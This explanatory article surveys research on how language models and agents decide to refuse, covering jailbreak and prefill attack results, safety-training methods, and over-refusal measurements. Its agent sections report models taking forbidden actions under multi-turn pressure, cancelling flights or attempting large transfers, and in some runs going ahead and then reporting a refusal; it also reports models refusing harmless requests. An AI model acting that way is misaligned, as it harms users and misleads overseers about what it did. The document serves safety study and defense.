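| Training examples | Llama, plain requests | Qwen, plain requests | Llama, jailbreaks | Qwen, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
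| 5,600 chosen by a judge model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the 700 examples achieved most of the benefit of training on the full set and lowered scores on a general knowledge test slightly less. But the comparison didn't include a random sample of 700, which might have worked nearly as well. In separate tests reported in *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), training on 1,000 curated examples, chosen without reference to any cliff, cut the distilled Llama's attack success rate from 37.3% to 0.3%. The result shows that a little training can repair these models, but it is only weak evidence that the cliff explains what was wrong.

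### At the start or at the end?

One study found the outcome forming in the first sentence, and the other found refusal collapsing in the last tokens. Both used DeepSeek's distilled Llama and Qwen, so a difference in models cannot explain the discrepancy. Their measures differ more, since resampling tests when an outcome is settled, while the probe tests what can be read from the activations at each point.

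It is also doubtful that the plateau represents an intention to refuse. In the probe's training data, all the refused requests were harmful and all the answered ones were harmless, so the probe could do well by detecting harm rather than an intention to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm separately from refusal.

*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports similar evidence from a small experiment with a medical model. A signal of safety concern appeared while the model read 11 of 14 requests that it later refused and none of 20 harmless ones. It also appeared for all six harmful requests that the model answered. A separate refusal signal formed mainly as the model began its answer, and it never formed in those six cases. The plateau in Yin and colleagues' data may likewise reflect recognition of harm.

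On that reading, both findings could describe the same trace. Suppose the distilled Llama opens its thinking by taking on a harmful task, and all ten continuations from that point comply. The activations still register harm throughout the thinking, which keeps the probe's score high. At the closing tokens, attention heads collect information from the thinking, and the score falls. The probe would then detect the outcome only at the end, even though the first sentence had already settled it.

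One of Yin and colleagues' own tests fits this account. When they cut the thinking short and made the model answer immediately, the cliff was shallower and the model refused more often. Something in the thinking text was making it more likely to comply.

The choice of prompts also matters. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests whose outcome depended on the trace but barely varied once the trace was complete. The end of the thinking can affect the outcome least for such requests. Across all their prompts, the distilled models' answers still varied after a complete trace, so the closing tokens could change the outcome for some requests. Applying the probe and the resampling to the same traces would show how often they do.

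Other measurements in the distilled models suggest that refusal is decided at the start of the thinking. Yang and colleagues projected the activations onto refusal directions taken from related chat models. The signal remained fairly strong through the prompt and dropped at the first generated token. Inserting a single safety-related word at that position lowered the attack success rate from 37.4% to 4.5% in Llama and from 49.2% to 20.1% in Qwen. The team also trained an artificial token that worked even better there but gave no protection when placed before the user's prompt.

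The early drop does not by itself determine whether the model will refuse. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all traces began with a word such as "Okay", including those that ended in a refusal. The drop is also hard to reconcile with the plateau, since in the same models one measure of refusal collapses at the first token of the thinking while the other stays high until the last few. At least one of the measures must be tracking something other than an intention to refuse.

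The start of the thinking seems to matter most. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) reports that, in six models that handle images as well as text, inserting a short warning within the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough to redirect the whole reply. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found something similar when models chose whether to call a tool. A probe could often predict the choice before the thinking began, and when steering reversed it, the model often justified the new choice in its thinking.

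The widest survey is by Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, who tested Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and two other open models. A probe on the first token of the thinking ranked a refused request above an answered one between 84% and 95% of the time. The team also cut traces at several points and sampled eight answers from each cut. If q is the share that refuse, the variation at a cut is

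4q(1 − q)

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. After only 20% of the thinking, it averaged less than 0.2. A value of 0.2 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5.

This appears to contradict the gradual change that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in gpt-oss, but the prompts again differ. Ri and colleagues averaged over a broad mixture of requests, many of which probably get the same response whatever the model writes. The probe can score well by telling such requests apart. It cannot distinguish two traces for the same prompt that begin with the same token, even if they end differently.

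Ri and colleagues also compared the activations for refused and answered requests along the whole trace. The two groups were well separated at the start and end of the thinking but closer together in the middle. A cliff could produce the separation at the end if the refusal signal falls in traces that lead to compliance and holds in the rest.

The thinking sometimes appears to change direction without affecting the answer. Between 15% and 34% of traces swung at least once between sentences that leaned towards refusing and ones that leaned towards complying. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers before and after each swing and found no significant change in 71% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. About three-quarters of the swings came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. The swings that did change the outcome nearly always moved it in the direction their wording suggested.

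Thinking also did not make the models better at judging requests overall. With thinking switched on, 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome. Three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss refused both more often.

### Rewarding recovery from bad reasoning

If the first sentences have so much influence, a developer can train a model to recover from bad ones. Peng and colleagues first measured how strongly early reasoning steers a model, using five DeepSeek distilled models. When they prefilled the safest model's thinking with 200 words from the least safe model, the safest model's share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. Prefilling the least safe model's thinking with 200 words from the safest raised its share from 14.0% to 51.1%.

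Their method, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning. In half of the safety-related training prompts, the thinking begins with up to 500 words of flawed reasoning written by another model. This reasoning leads towards complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The model writes the rest of the thinking and the answer, and its reward depends only on the answer. Training updates only the tokens the model wrote. Continuing the flawed reasoning earns little reward, so the model has to learn to abandon it.

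The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts, using the distilled Llama. The last column gives the helpfulness score on XSTest's harmless questions.

| Training | Safe, harmful requests | Safe, flawed reasoning prefilled | Safe, jailbreaks | Helpful, harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 90.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 78.0% |
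| RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 91.9% |

Ordinary training and RECAP both made the model safer, but only ordinary training made it more prone to over-refusal. In a larger distilled Qwen model, the two methods tied on plain harmful requests and on XSTest, but RECAP still did better under flawed reasoning (98.1% against 80.5%) and jailbreaks.

The supplied reasoning had to be flawed for the training to help. When Peng and colleagues supplied safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with no prefill, because it could earn the reward by simply continuing that reasoning. Supplying flawed reasoning for every harmful training prompt also worked less well than supplying it for half of them, because the model then never practiced starting safely by itself.

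In one stress test, the team replaced the entire trace with flawed reasoning, so the model had to answer without any thinking of its own. The RECAP-trained Llama still gave safe answers 98.1% of the time, and the ordinarily trained one did so 70.3% of the time. Both models could therefore refuse when they began to answer, even after a trace that argued for compliance. However, another model had written those traces, so they may have influenced the answers less than the model's own reasoning would have.

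That mismatch is the main criticism in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Self-ReSET*, a successor to RECAP from researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and other institutions. Fixed prefills cover only some of the ways in which reasoning can go wrong, and a model's own mistakes change as training proceeds. Self-ReSET therefore collects the mistakes during training:

1. The model thinks about a training prompt while a guard model labels each token of the thinking as safe or unsafe.
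2. If two consecutive tokens are unsafe, the software cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores what came before, including that token.
3. The model later restarts from the stored fragment and earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is safe, or 0 if it is not.

The store has a fixed size and drops its oldest fragments first, so the model practises on recent mistakes. On harmless prompts, the model earns a reward only if it answers safely without refusing. The team reports that the model became more robust, especially against unfamiliar jailbreaks, without getting worse at mathematics or refusing more harmless prompts. Unlike RECAP, the method stores only unsafe reasoning, so the model gets no direct practice in recovering from a needless refusal.

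Harder tests give some reason for caution about over-refusal. Ri and colleagues tried six other training methods on requests chosen because standard ones had become too easy. One method cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its over-refusal rate from 6.0% to 44.6%. Most of the methods reduced one kind of error but increased the other. RECAP and Self-ReSET were not among the six. Both teams measured over-refusal partly or wholly on XSTest, where Qwen3-8B refuses hardly any harmless questions even without extra training.

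## Deciding before the answer begins

A reasoning model often settles whether to refuse early in its thinking, but the text doesn't show where. Some researchers have trained models to state a decision in a fixed place before they answer. The case for this is strong, because deciding early takes little compute and produces no harmful text. A program can also read a stated decision, and in some designs an operator can adjust how readily the model refuses without retraining it. Safety training often acts mainly on a reply's first few tokens, so the developer may as well use them to state the decision. The known weakness is that anyone who can prefill those tokens can also write the decision.

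### A written decision before each reply

In ShallowDefend, the model writes two lines before every reply. In the first, it assesses what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm. In the second, it gives a one-word decision, "comply" or "refuse". It then writes its reply with both lines in context. Ma and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Davis, designed the method to defend against attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns.

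Because the decision is a single word, a simple rule can score it. The team trained the model on scripted conversations, half of them attacks and half harmless, and scored only the last turn, where an attack makes its real request. The model received a reward of 1 if its decision matched the type of conversation and a reply followed, and 0 otherwise. Without the second condition, it could have received a reward of 1 on an attack by writing "refuse" and stopping. The rule did not check whether the reply agreed with the decision.

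The table gives results for this version. The human-written attacks are one of the five attack sets. XSB, like XSTest, consists of harmless prompts that a cautious model might refuse.

| Model | Safe, five attack sets | Safe, human-written attacks | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, told to decide first | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
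| Llama, trained to decide first | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, told to decide first | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen, trained to decide first | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

The best competing defenses trained on the same data averaged 86.3% for Llama and 85.7% for Qwen across the five attack sets. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, but that understates it, since both trained models refused more than half of the XSB prompts. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so the results give little evidence of how well the defense would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

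The decision line mattered more for safety than the assessment. In a version of Llama trained with a judge model's verdict as the reward, removing the decision line made the model less safe on every attack set, and less safe than the original Llama on human-written attacks. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less but increased over-refusal.

Ma and colleagues also repeated the KL comparison that had revealed shallow alignment in Llama 2, this time between the trained model and the same model instructed to decide first but not trained to. The divergence extended across the positions where the assessment usually falls, peaked near where the decision usually comes, and then faded. Both versions diverged from the original chat model starting at the first token, because the original begins answering immediately.

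This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the team scored all the models on the same replies, which were written by the original model and contain no assessment or decision. The peak therefore only marks where the trained model would normally have been deciding.

Overwriting the decision is a more direct test. On the final turns of 104 attacks, the team replaced the model's two lines with standard ones ending in a chosen decision. The untrained models always replied safely after "refuse" and lost most of their safety after "comply". Even after "comply", the trained models stayed far safer than the untrained ones, and the trained Llama in the table was about as safe as when it made its own decision.

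Training evidently changed how the models reply as well as what they decide. That helps against tampering, but it also means that an operator who corrects a mistaken "refuse" to "comply" might still get a refusal. The team overwrote decisions only on harmful requests, so nobody knows how often that would happen.

### A decision in a single token

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, had earlier reduced the decision to one token. They trained Llama 3 8B to start every reply with either a refuse token or a respond token. When the model is in use, the software reads the probability of the refuse token and inserts it if

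P(refuse | prompt) > T

where the operator chooses the threshold T. A low T makes the model refuse more. The operator can test many thresholds cheaply, because each prompt needs only one pass through the model and no written reply.

Most of the test questions had nothing to do with harm. Safety was one of five categories, which also included incomplete questions and requests for the model's personal opinions. The model already refused over 99% of the safety questions. At T = 0.1, the share of answerable questions it refused rose from 13.3% to 22.8%. Separate tokens for each category gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for just two categories raised correct refusals in them by about five and eight percentage points, while mistaken refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

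The reply does not always match the token. Of 1,048 replies that began with the refuse token, 29 went on to answer, and of 323 that began with the respond token, 46 refused. Many of the 29 were replies to requests for opinions, and they contained a disclaimer that the model had none, followed by useful information.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, used a method that requires no training. They collected 72 refusals from a model, counted the first tokens, and then forced every reply, to harmful and harmless requests alike, to begin with a token drawn from that list. The token was "I" 87.5% of the time for Llama 2, and always for Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and several much larger models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

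Across eight attacks, the average success rate fell from 78.5% to 8.0% for Vicuna, an older open model, and from 50.8% to 15.0% for Qwen2.5. The team counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but GPT-4's harmfulness ratings for Qwen2.5 also fell. Generation took about 2% longer. Part of the effect may come from disrupting the reply's usual opening, since forcing the neutral word "Hi" cut one attack's success rate on Vicuna from 88% to 46%. The trigger token cut it to 6%.

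Forcing a response to start with "I" makes a refusal easier to begin but still lets the model answer, since "I" can lead to either "I cannot" or "I'm glad you asked". This explains why the method adds few needless refusals and why it sometimes fails to stop harmful answers. On XSTest, refusals rose by one or two percentage points in three models, though in Gemma 2 they rose from 12.0% to 20.8%. In one failure, Vicuna continued from the forced "I" by saying it had improved some code, then supplied the harmful content.

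### Reasoning over a written policy

A single token leaves no room to weigh a difficult request. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, has the model reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trains a model this way:

1. Each training prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behavior, that has its own written policy. The developers add the policy to the prompt, with an instruction to consult it before answering.
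2. A reasoning model writes its thinking and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, discards examples with unsafe answers.
3. The developers train the model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so it has to recall the rules for itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on whether the model was right to refuse or comply.

Training of this kind can produce very firm decisions, as it seems to have done in gpt-oss-20b, whose answers hardly varied once it had finished thinking.

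But a model can apply a rule firmly and still misread the request. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI asked o3 a technical question about igniting a firework composition from a distance, and it worked out the details and answered in full. When they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording, o3 refused in a single sentence. Its decision depended on the prompt's apparent intent, although the information would have been equally useful to someone with bad intentions in both cases.

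### Judging the answer instead of the request

The main objection to making a yes-or-no decision from the prompt is that many requests in biology and computer security are dual-use, so the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful purposes. A model that must either comply or refuse will turn away students and researchers or give dangerous detail to anyone who asks politely. OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, is based on the content of the answer.

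The new method keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment but gives the model three options: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the final answer's safety s from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1. The total reward is

r = h × s

A detailed harmful answer with h = 1 and s = 0 would score 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would score 0.1, and a refusal that points to a licensed professional and offers a checklist might score 0.6. A mostly useful answer with a borderline detail, at h = 0.9 and s = 0.5, would score 0.45, so the model would do better by leaving the detail out.

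OpenAI first used this training in GPT-5. When asked the firework question, the model began with "Sorry" and declined to give the numbers. It then recommended official standards and offered several kinds of safe help, so an opening apology no longer indicates how much help will follow.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged pairs of replies to prompts about illicit behavior.

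| Comparison | Safe, refusal training | Safe, safe-completions | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

Automatic grading on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users gave similar results. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of them had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

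The controlled comparison is the better evidence for the training method. In it, safety improved mainly on dual-use prompts and fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behavior. Automatically graded helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, but some of that gain came from the scoring rule, under which a bare refusal gets the lowest score by definition. The human judgments are more convincing because reviewers chose the reply they found more helpful.

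### How well the middle course works

A later test suggests that general answers are not reliably safe. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, ambiguous and malicious version of a request for help with the same task. They added four paraphrases of each ambiguous prompt and tested 20 models, most of them from developers other than OpenAI.

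For ambiguous prompts, 58.1% of general answers on the requested topic were unsafe, compared with 52.1% of direct answers. General answers can still explain how something works or where it is weak. When a model replaced the request with a safer task and gave concrete help with that, only 18.7% of answers were unsafe. Models may have chosen general answers for the riskiest prompts, which would make these answers look worse than they are. The automatic grader was also least reliable on ambiguous prompts, though grading errors are hard to accept as the explanation for a gap of nearly 40 points.

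In 25.4% of the paraphrase sets, small changes in wording led a model to answer some versions safely and others unsafely. The brittleness that OpenAI had criticized in o3 was therefore also common among models in 2026.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest for help given within safe limits, at 0.56 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.42. Uppaal and colleagues took the ambiguous prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked the model, without showing it its earlier answer, what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 more often classified the prompt as calling for a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had written the unsafe detail. Judging the request correctly had not been enough to keep the answer safe, which is an argument for also checking the answer as the model writes it.

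Some newer models rarely give partial answers in biology. On dual-use research prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time, and GPT-5.5 refused 87.2% of the time and partly answered 6.8%. GPT-5.4 Mini refused 27.2% and partly answered 21.3%. As a compromise, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but steers the model's activations so that it explains its refusals and offers safer alternatives.

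### When the early refusal is wrong

When a model mistakenly refuses at the start, the user gets no answer, and training can make such mistakes more likely. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed only the harmful part of harmful training requests. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. A Llama 3 model without its usual safeguards refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After training on refusals mixed with ordinary harmless examples, it refused 71.4%. The model had learned to associate refusal with everything in the harmful requests, including harmless details such as the cabinet.

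Harmless examples built from the same requests corrected much of this. With 248 of them, the model refused 1.0% of school mathematics questions, compared with 95.8% after training with about 22,000 general examples. However, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

The position of the refusal in the training replies also affects how often a model answers harmless questions. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained base models on the same safety examples, moving only the sentence that declines the request. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions when that sentence came first, 58% when it came in the middle, and 60% when it came at the end. When the replies gave reasons without any stock refusal, the model answered 71%. It complied with 2% or 3% of AdvBench's harmful requests in every case. On a second set of harmful requests,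 however, the version trained on reasons alone complied with 6%, up from 2%.

Kim and Kim argue that stock refusals teach a model to react to alarming words. When the refusal comes first, the model also has to decide before it has written anything about the request. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that over-refusal rose when they removed the assessment from ShallowDefend.

Starting to refuse a harmless request would matter less if models then changed course and answered. None of these studies tests this directly by beginning the reply to a harmless request with a refusal and counting how often the model recovers. In the closest experiment, Gu and colleagues forced Llama 2 to begin every reply with the first few tokens of a refusal. Average quality on ordinary requests fell by 1.5% with one token, about 11% with two, and about 24% with four.

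A 24% drop from a starting score of 4.1 out of 5 leaves about 3.1. Another defense in the same comparison, which seems to have replaced most harmless replies with a stock refusal, scored 1.7. So Llama 2 probably went on to help in many cases, but polite refusals can score well for clarity, and the team did not count how often this happened.

Ordinary tests of over-refusal can miss cases where a model starts to refuse and then helps. In an example from Kim and Kim, a model was asked how to blow up a balloon. It apologized, declined and urged caution with balloons, then started to recommend something for anyone who wanted to learn how. Their grading puts partial refusals and overly cautious answers in one category, separate from real compliance, so it cannot show how often a refusal turned into a useful answer. The 29 answers that followed Jain and colleagues' refuse token show that a model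 can still answer after signaling a refusal, but some of those answers were to requests it should have refused.

Developers could train models to recover from mistaken refusals by starting replies to harmless requests with a refusal and rewarding a useful answer. They already train models in a similar way to refuse after a reply has begun to comply with a harmful request. RECAP does something similar with a model's thinking.

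## Agents: refusing after the work has started

A model that decides whether to refuse before it starts answering can use only the request, which is often not enough for an agent. An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It writes a tool call, such as a command to read a file or send an email. Software runs the call and adds the result, called an observation, to the context before the model continues. The agent's trajectory is its full sequence of thoughts, tool calls and observations on one task.

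An agent can refuse at any step, but refusing does not reverse the steps it has already taken. Software can remove withdrawn text from a chat reply, but it cannot recall a sent message, and it can restore a deleted file only if a copy exists. In a run that ends in a refusal, the agent may therefore have done lasting damage before it committed to refusing.

A decision made before the work starts can prevent only the harm that the request reveals. Some requests are openly harmful, such as a question about how to pick the pocket of the person in a photograph. Other requests are harmless, but a tool's output reveals a problem, as when an agent opens a document to summarize it and finds a confidentiality notice. In other tasks, the harm arises only from the sequence of steps. An office assistant may be allowed to summarize a sales report and to look up customer records, but sending those records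 to an outsider would be a leak.

### The same request in chat and with tools

A model that refuses a request in chat may carry it out with tools, even when the request is openly harmful. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark that supplies the tools for each task. They changed the setup from chat to tool use in stages, and the table gives refusal rates for five of the models.

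| Model | Chat | Agent-style system prompt | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Refusal fell in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The agent-style prompt had little effect by itself. Making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the fall, even though the instructions asked for an answer in prose. In that condition, the system prompt also told the model to call tools, which contradicted the request for prose. Without this contradiction, visible tools still accounted for 23% to 62% of the fall.

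The team measured compliance differently in the two settings, which may explain part of the gap. A judge model read the chat replies, but when tools were visible, the team checked for calls to the relevant functions. The team might therefore have counted a harmful answer in prose as a refusal, and if so, the true effect of seeing the tools would be larger than the table shows.

When the models had tools, they still had information that a task was harmful. A harm direction computed from chat activations ranked a harmful task above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time. But at the same level of this signal, the models refused less often with tools than without them, especially when the signal was fairly weak. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

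When a model refused a request both in chat and with tools, the refusal with tools was also easier to overturn. The team gave an automated attack 40 steps to find prompt text that overturned each refusal. For Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests with tools and 25% in chat. For Llama-3.1-70B, it succeeded on 100% with tools and 0% in chat.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap request by request. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a chat version and matching versions for a model with tools. Twenty fixed rules flagged unsafe calls, such as a wire transfer without an approval ticket. The main measure was

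divergence = (chat refusals whose tool version led to an unsafe call) / (all chat refusals)

Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat, but its divergence was 52%, so it made an unsafe tool call for more than half of the requests it had refused. Divergence was 29% for a Mistral model, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, 13% for Gemma-3-27B and 10% for Command R 7B. Command R's figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

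A safety reminder in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. Compared with a neutral prompt, it cut divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

The tool versions of the requests named the tools to use, so the wording changed along with the setting. Refusals still fell when Rodríguez and colleagues kept the original request and changed only the surrounding instructions, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the calls without executing them, so their figures measure attempts rather than damage.

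In four of the five models, activations along a refusal direction were weaker when tools were available. Restoring them to their level in chat eliminated 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because Gemma stopped calling tools altogether. At least 80% of the remaining calls were still unsafe in every model. The direction therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts, which is a serious limitation for an agent that needs to decline one step and continue with the others. The result may partly reflect a poorly chosen direction, since ablating it should have made the models refuse less in chat but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more.

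### Refusal after several tool calls

These two studies examined the model's first response. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) let models make a series of tool calls before answering. They gave nearly 8,000 harmful requests about pictures to 11 models that handle images and text. Each model answered the requests once without tools and once with tools for zooming in, labeling objects, reading text and running code on the image. The tools mostly examine the picture, so they add little ability to do harm.

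Every model had a higher rate of failing to refuse when it had tools, on all three sets of requests. The average rate rose from about 32% to 38%. For Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 13.6% to 18.1%, for GPT-5.4 from 14.6% to 16.8%, and for GLM-5V-Turbo from 38.7% to 51.3%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate also rose with Google's built-in image tools, from 33.1% to 48.2%, so the team's own tool software was not the cause.

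The team then looked only at requests that a model had refused without tools. With tools available, the failure rate was close to zero when the model made no calls, and it rose steadily with one, two, and three or more calls. But the models chose how many calls to make. A model that is about to refuse is unlikely to examine a picture three times, so a long series of calls may mean that it has already started to help.

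Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool output makes the harmful request less prominent. To test this, they discarded the model's final answer, repeated the original question and picture in a new user message, and had the model answer again without tools. The failure rate fell in every model, by 7.6% on average. The paper does not specify whether this is a relative change or a change in percentage points. If it is relative, the rate fell by about three percentage points, roughly half of what the tools had added. If it is in percentage points, the rate fell by more than the tools had added.

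The new message also gave the model a second attempt from a new assistant header, which can bring back refusals by itself. Testing a neutral message in the same place would have shown how much of the improvement came from the second attempt. The improvement probably didn't come from seeing the picture again. In another test, a fake zoom tool returned the original picture unchanged, and the failure rate was about 34%, the same as with a real zoom tool.

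Tool use also changed how refusals began. Among requests that a model refused in both settings, 81% of the replies without tools opened by declining or by raising a safety concern. With tools, 52% opened by describing the picture. A monitor that checks only the first few words would miss many of the refusals made with tools.

### Problems discovered during the task

An agent may also need to stop when nobody has asked for anything malicious. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for a single change that makes it wrong to act, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two conflicting records. In 97 pairs, the agent can discover the problem only by using its tools. An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the first task and either refuses the second or asks the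 user for clarification, so an agent that always refused would score zero.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but declined only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping than at acting.

The kind of problem mattered more than when it appeared, and problems that appeared midway were not generally harder. Averaged over the models, agents passed 36% of pairs in which the request itself called for a high-stakes action and 55% of pairs in which a risk emerged during the work. They did worst when sources conflicted, passing 28% of pairs.

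In 74% of the failures on problems that appeared midway, the agent went ahead even though a tool had already returned the warning sign. Agents were also no more careful when a task involved changing something in the outside world. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of those tasks and in 61.8% of tasks that only required a report.

Liu and colleagues sorted all the runs in which the agent should have stopped:

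| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and refused or asked a question | 59.9% |
| Held back without saying that it was refusing | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead and then reported that it had refused | 2.6% |

The last outcome is rare but particularly dangerous, because the user believes that nothing has happened. It occurred in about one in ten of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks that involved changing something. In one task, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the balance in the simulated account was too low.

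### Harm spread over many turns

When harm depends on the sequence of steps, a test has to follow the whole trajectory. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations averaging 14.7 turns, in which a second model played the user and adapted to what the agent did. The user might rephrase a request after a refusal, or claim that a manager had already approved it if the agent asked for authorization. Permissions could also expire during the task, so an action allowed early on could be forbidden later.

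The table shows how often six of the 13 agents took a forbidden action when the conversation ended after one, four or eight turns or ran to its full length. The last column shows how often they refused closely matched tasks that the rules allowed.

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length | Permitted tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 16% |
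| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% | 29% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% | 32% |

A one-turn test would miss most of these failures, because longer conversations give the user more chances. Later turns are not necessarily riskier than early ones. If GPT-4o had an independent 5% risk of failing at each turn, it would fail in about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) of four-turn conversations, but the measured figure was 11%. Some agents resist however often the user tries.

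Failure rates were also lower when the simulated user could not see the agent's previous reply and so could not adapt to it. Over the full conversation, GPT-4o's rate was 11% instead of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 1% instead of 4%.

Asif and colleagues also plotted when 16 unsafe runs failed. None failed in the first four turns, and half had failed by turn 11. These runs cannot be typical of all the agents, because Mistral Large 3 failed in 18% of conversations after a single turn.

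Some agents refused a forbidden action and then carried it out later in the same conversation. This was uncommon in the strongest models and much more common in weaker ones. The user can keep trying to overturn a refusal as long as the conversation continues.

### Training an agent to check and refuse

A refusal that ends the run removes that opportunity. In March 2026, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, proposed a training method called MOSAIC that makes refusal one of the agent's available actions. At each step:

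1. The agent writes a plan for what to do next.
2. It can add a safety check, which considers possible harm, changes to permissions, effects that it could not undo and anything suspicious in recent tool output. The model learns when to include one.
3. It calls a tool, gives its final answer or calls a refusal tool. The refusal tool records a reason and ends the run.

The team trained the agents with reinforcement learning. For each task, the agent produced four trajectories, and a judge model compared every pair and chose the safer and more appropriate one. A trajectory earned 1 point for each comparison it won and half a point for each tie. Suppose the agent refuses a malicious instruction at once in one trajectory, follows it for several steps before refusing in another, and carries it out completely in the other two. These trajectories might earn 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5 points. A reward based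 only on the final outcome could treat the two refusals as equal, although the second came after some of the damage. Smaller terms in the reward encouraged correct formatting and discouraged long steps.

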